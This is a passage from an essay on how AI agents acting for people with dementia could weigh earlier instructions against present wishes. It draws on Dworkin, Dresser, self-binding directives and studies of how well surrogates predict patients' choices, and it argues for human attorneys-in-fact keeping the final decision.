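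Chang and colleagues also found that participants wanted an AI agent to have had years to learn about them before they needed it, but many healthy participants didn't want one yet. Some feared that accepting help would make decline more likely. People may therefore not start using AI agents until planning ahead has become difficult, unless they adopted them earlier for ordinary chores. Berlinger (2026) notes that nobody yet has long-term data on older adults' use of AI tools, so how their preferences change over the years is unknown.

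### Earlier instructions and present wishes

Even an AI agent that is entirely loyal to its principal has to know which of her wishes to follow. For example, a principal might write at 78 that her $40,000 education fund is for her grandchildren and that taxis are a waste of money. At 82, she has moderate dementia, and every Friday she asks the agent for a $60 taxi to the seaside, where she eats an ice cream and is plainly happy.

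The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier wishes should generally prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying ice cream, from critical interests, which come from a person's convictions about what makes her life go well. He thought someone with severe dementia can still enjoy things but can no longer form or revise such convictions, so the ones she held before should govern. He applied this to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. If she had earlier refused life-saving treatment in the event of dementia, Dworkin thought her doctors should respect the refusal, even though she now enjoyed her life.

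Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected in 1995 that people write such instructions with little idea of what dementia will be like for them. They can change their minds while they are well, but Margo no longer can, even though she would die as a result of her decision. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin had also underestimated people with dementia, many of whom still care about things in a way that goes beyond wanting pleasure.

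The Friday taxi costs $3,120 a year. Dresser would presumably let the principal have it. Dworkin might too, because her dislike of taxis is more a habit of thrift than a conviction about her life. Her wish to educate her grandchildren is a better candidate for a critical interest. The AI agent could therefore pay for the taxi from her income, and ask her attorney-in-fact before drawing on the education fund. Many such conflicts will turn out to be smaller than they look once someone asks why she gave the earlier instruction.

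People sometimes want their earlier instructions to override their later ones. In a self-binding directive, a person asks others to overrule her during a future episode of illness. Tania Gergel and colleagues surveyed 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder and reported in 2021 that 82% endorsed the idea. The survey was about mental health treatment, but many people who have emptied a bank account during mania might want the same protection for their money.

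Binding someone to an earlier instruction is harder to justify in dementia than in mania. A person who recovers from mania can review what their AI agent refused to do, then endorse or change the instruction. Someone whose dementia is getting worse will have no later chance to do this, so nobody can learn from them whether the instruction was a mistake. If they want to bind themselves, the directive should name the exact action, what triggers it, and a person who can release them from it.

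Building reconsideration into an instruction can help. Berridge (2024) describes a planning tool with which people living with dementia record their choices about technology in their care. They can ask to be consulted again in case their feelings change, to pause a device when they want privacy, and to stop using it if it makes them uncomfortable. Medical directives often lack such provisions. *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* (Asia Research News) reports that people file the forms years in advance and rarely look at them again. An AI agent could raise one old instruction each month in ordinary conversation. It should keep the old answer when it records a new one, in case someone in the room, such as the principal's son, influenced what she said.

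### Predicting what she would have wanted

The principal's attorney-in-fact will have to guess what she would want in situations she never mentioned. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. An AI agent that had read ten years of the principal's messages might do better, because it would have no inheritance at stake and could draw on remarks her family never heard. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writings to predict the patient's treatment choices.

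A provider could test how well the model predicts the principal's choices before anyone relied on it. While the principal is well, the provider could ask her 50 questions about money and care, withhold her answers from the model, and compare the model's predictions with her daughter's. At 68% accuracy, her daughter would get 34 right. If the model got 42 right, its predictions would be worth considering. But the test would measure only how well the model predicts her wishes at the time she answered, and those may change over the next four years.

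*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, goes further and considers chatbots that patients authorize to make medical decisions for them. It raises concerns about bias, consent and the trust of families. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a power of attorney can't appoint software. There is good reason to keep that rule even if the predictions become very accurate, because predicting that she would have given her son $4,000 is not the same as her deciding to give it. Competent adults sometimes do the opposite of what everyone expects, and the decision is still theirs. A prediction should therefore be used only after the AI agent has tried to explain the choice to her and she still can't make it.

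The AI agent's prediction of what the principal would choose should go to the person who has the power to decide, along with the messages it is based on. If the agent predicts that the principal would sell her house, the daughter who decides for her should be able to read the email in which she told a friend that the stairs were getting too much for her. The daughter may know that her mother wrote it the week after a knee operation and changed her mind by the summer.

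The dates of those messages also matter. If her son has lived with her for three years and often types on her phone, a model trained on her recent messages may reflect his wishes instead of hers. The AI agent should give more weight to what she wrote before he moved in, and tell whoever is deciding that it has done so.
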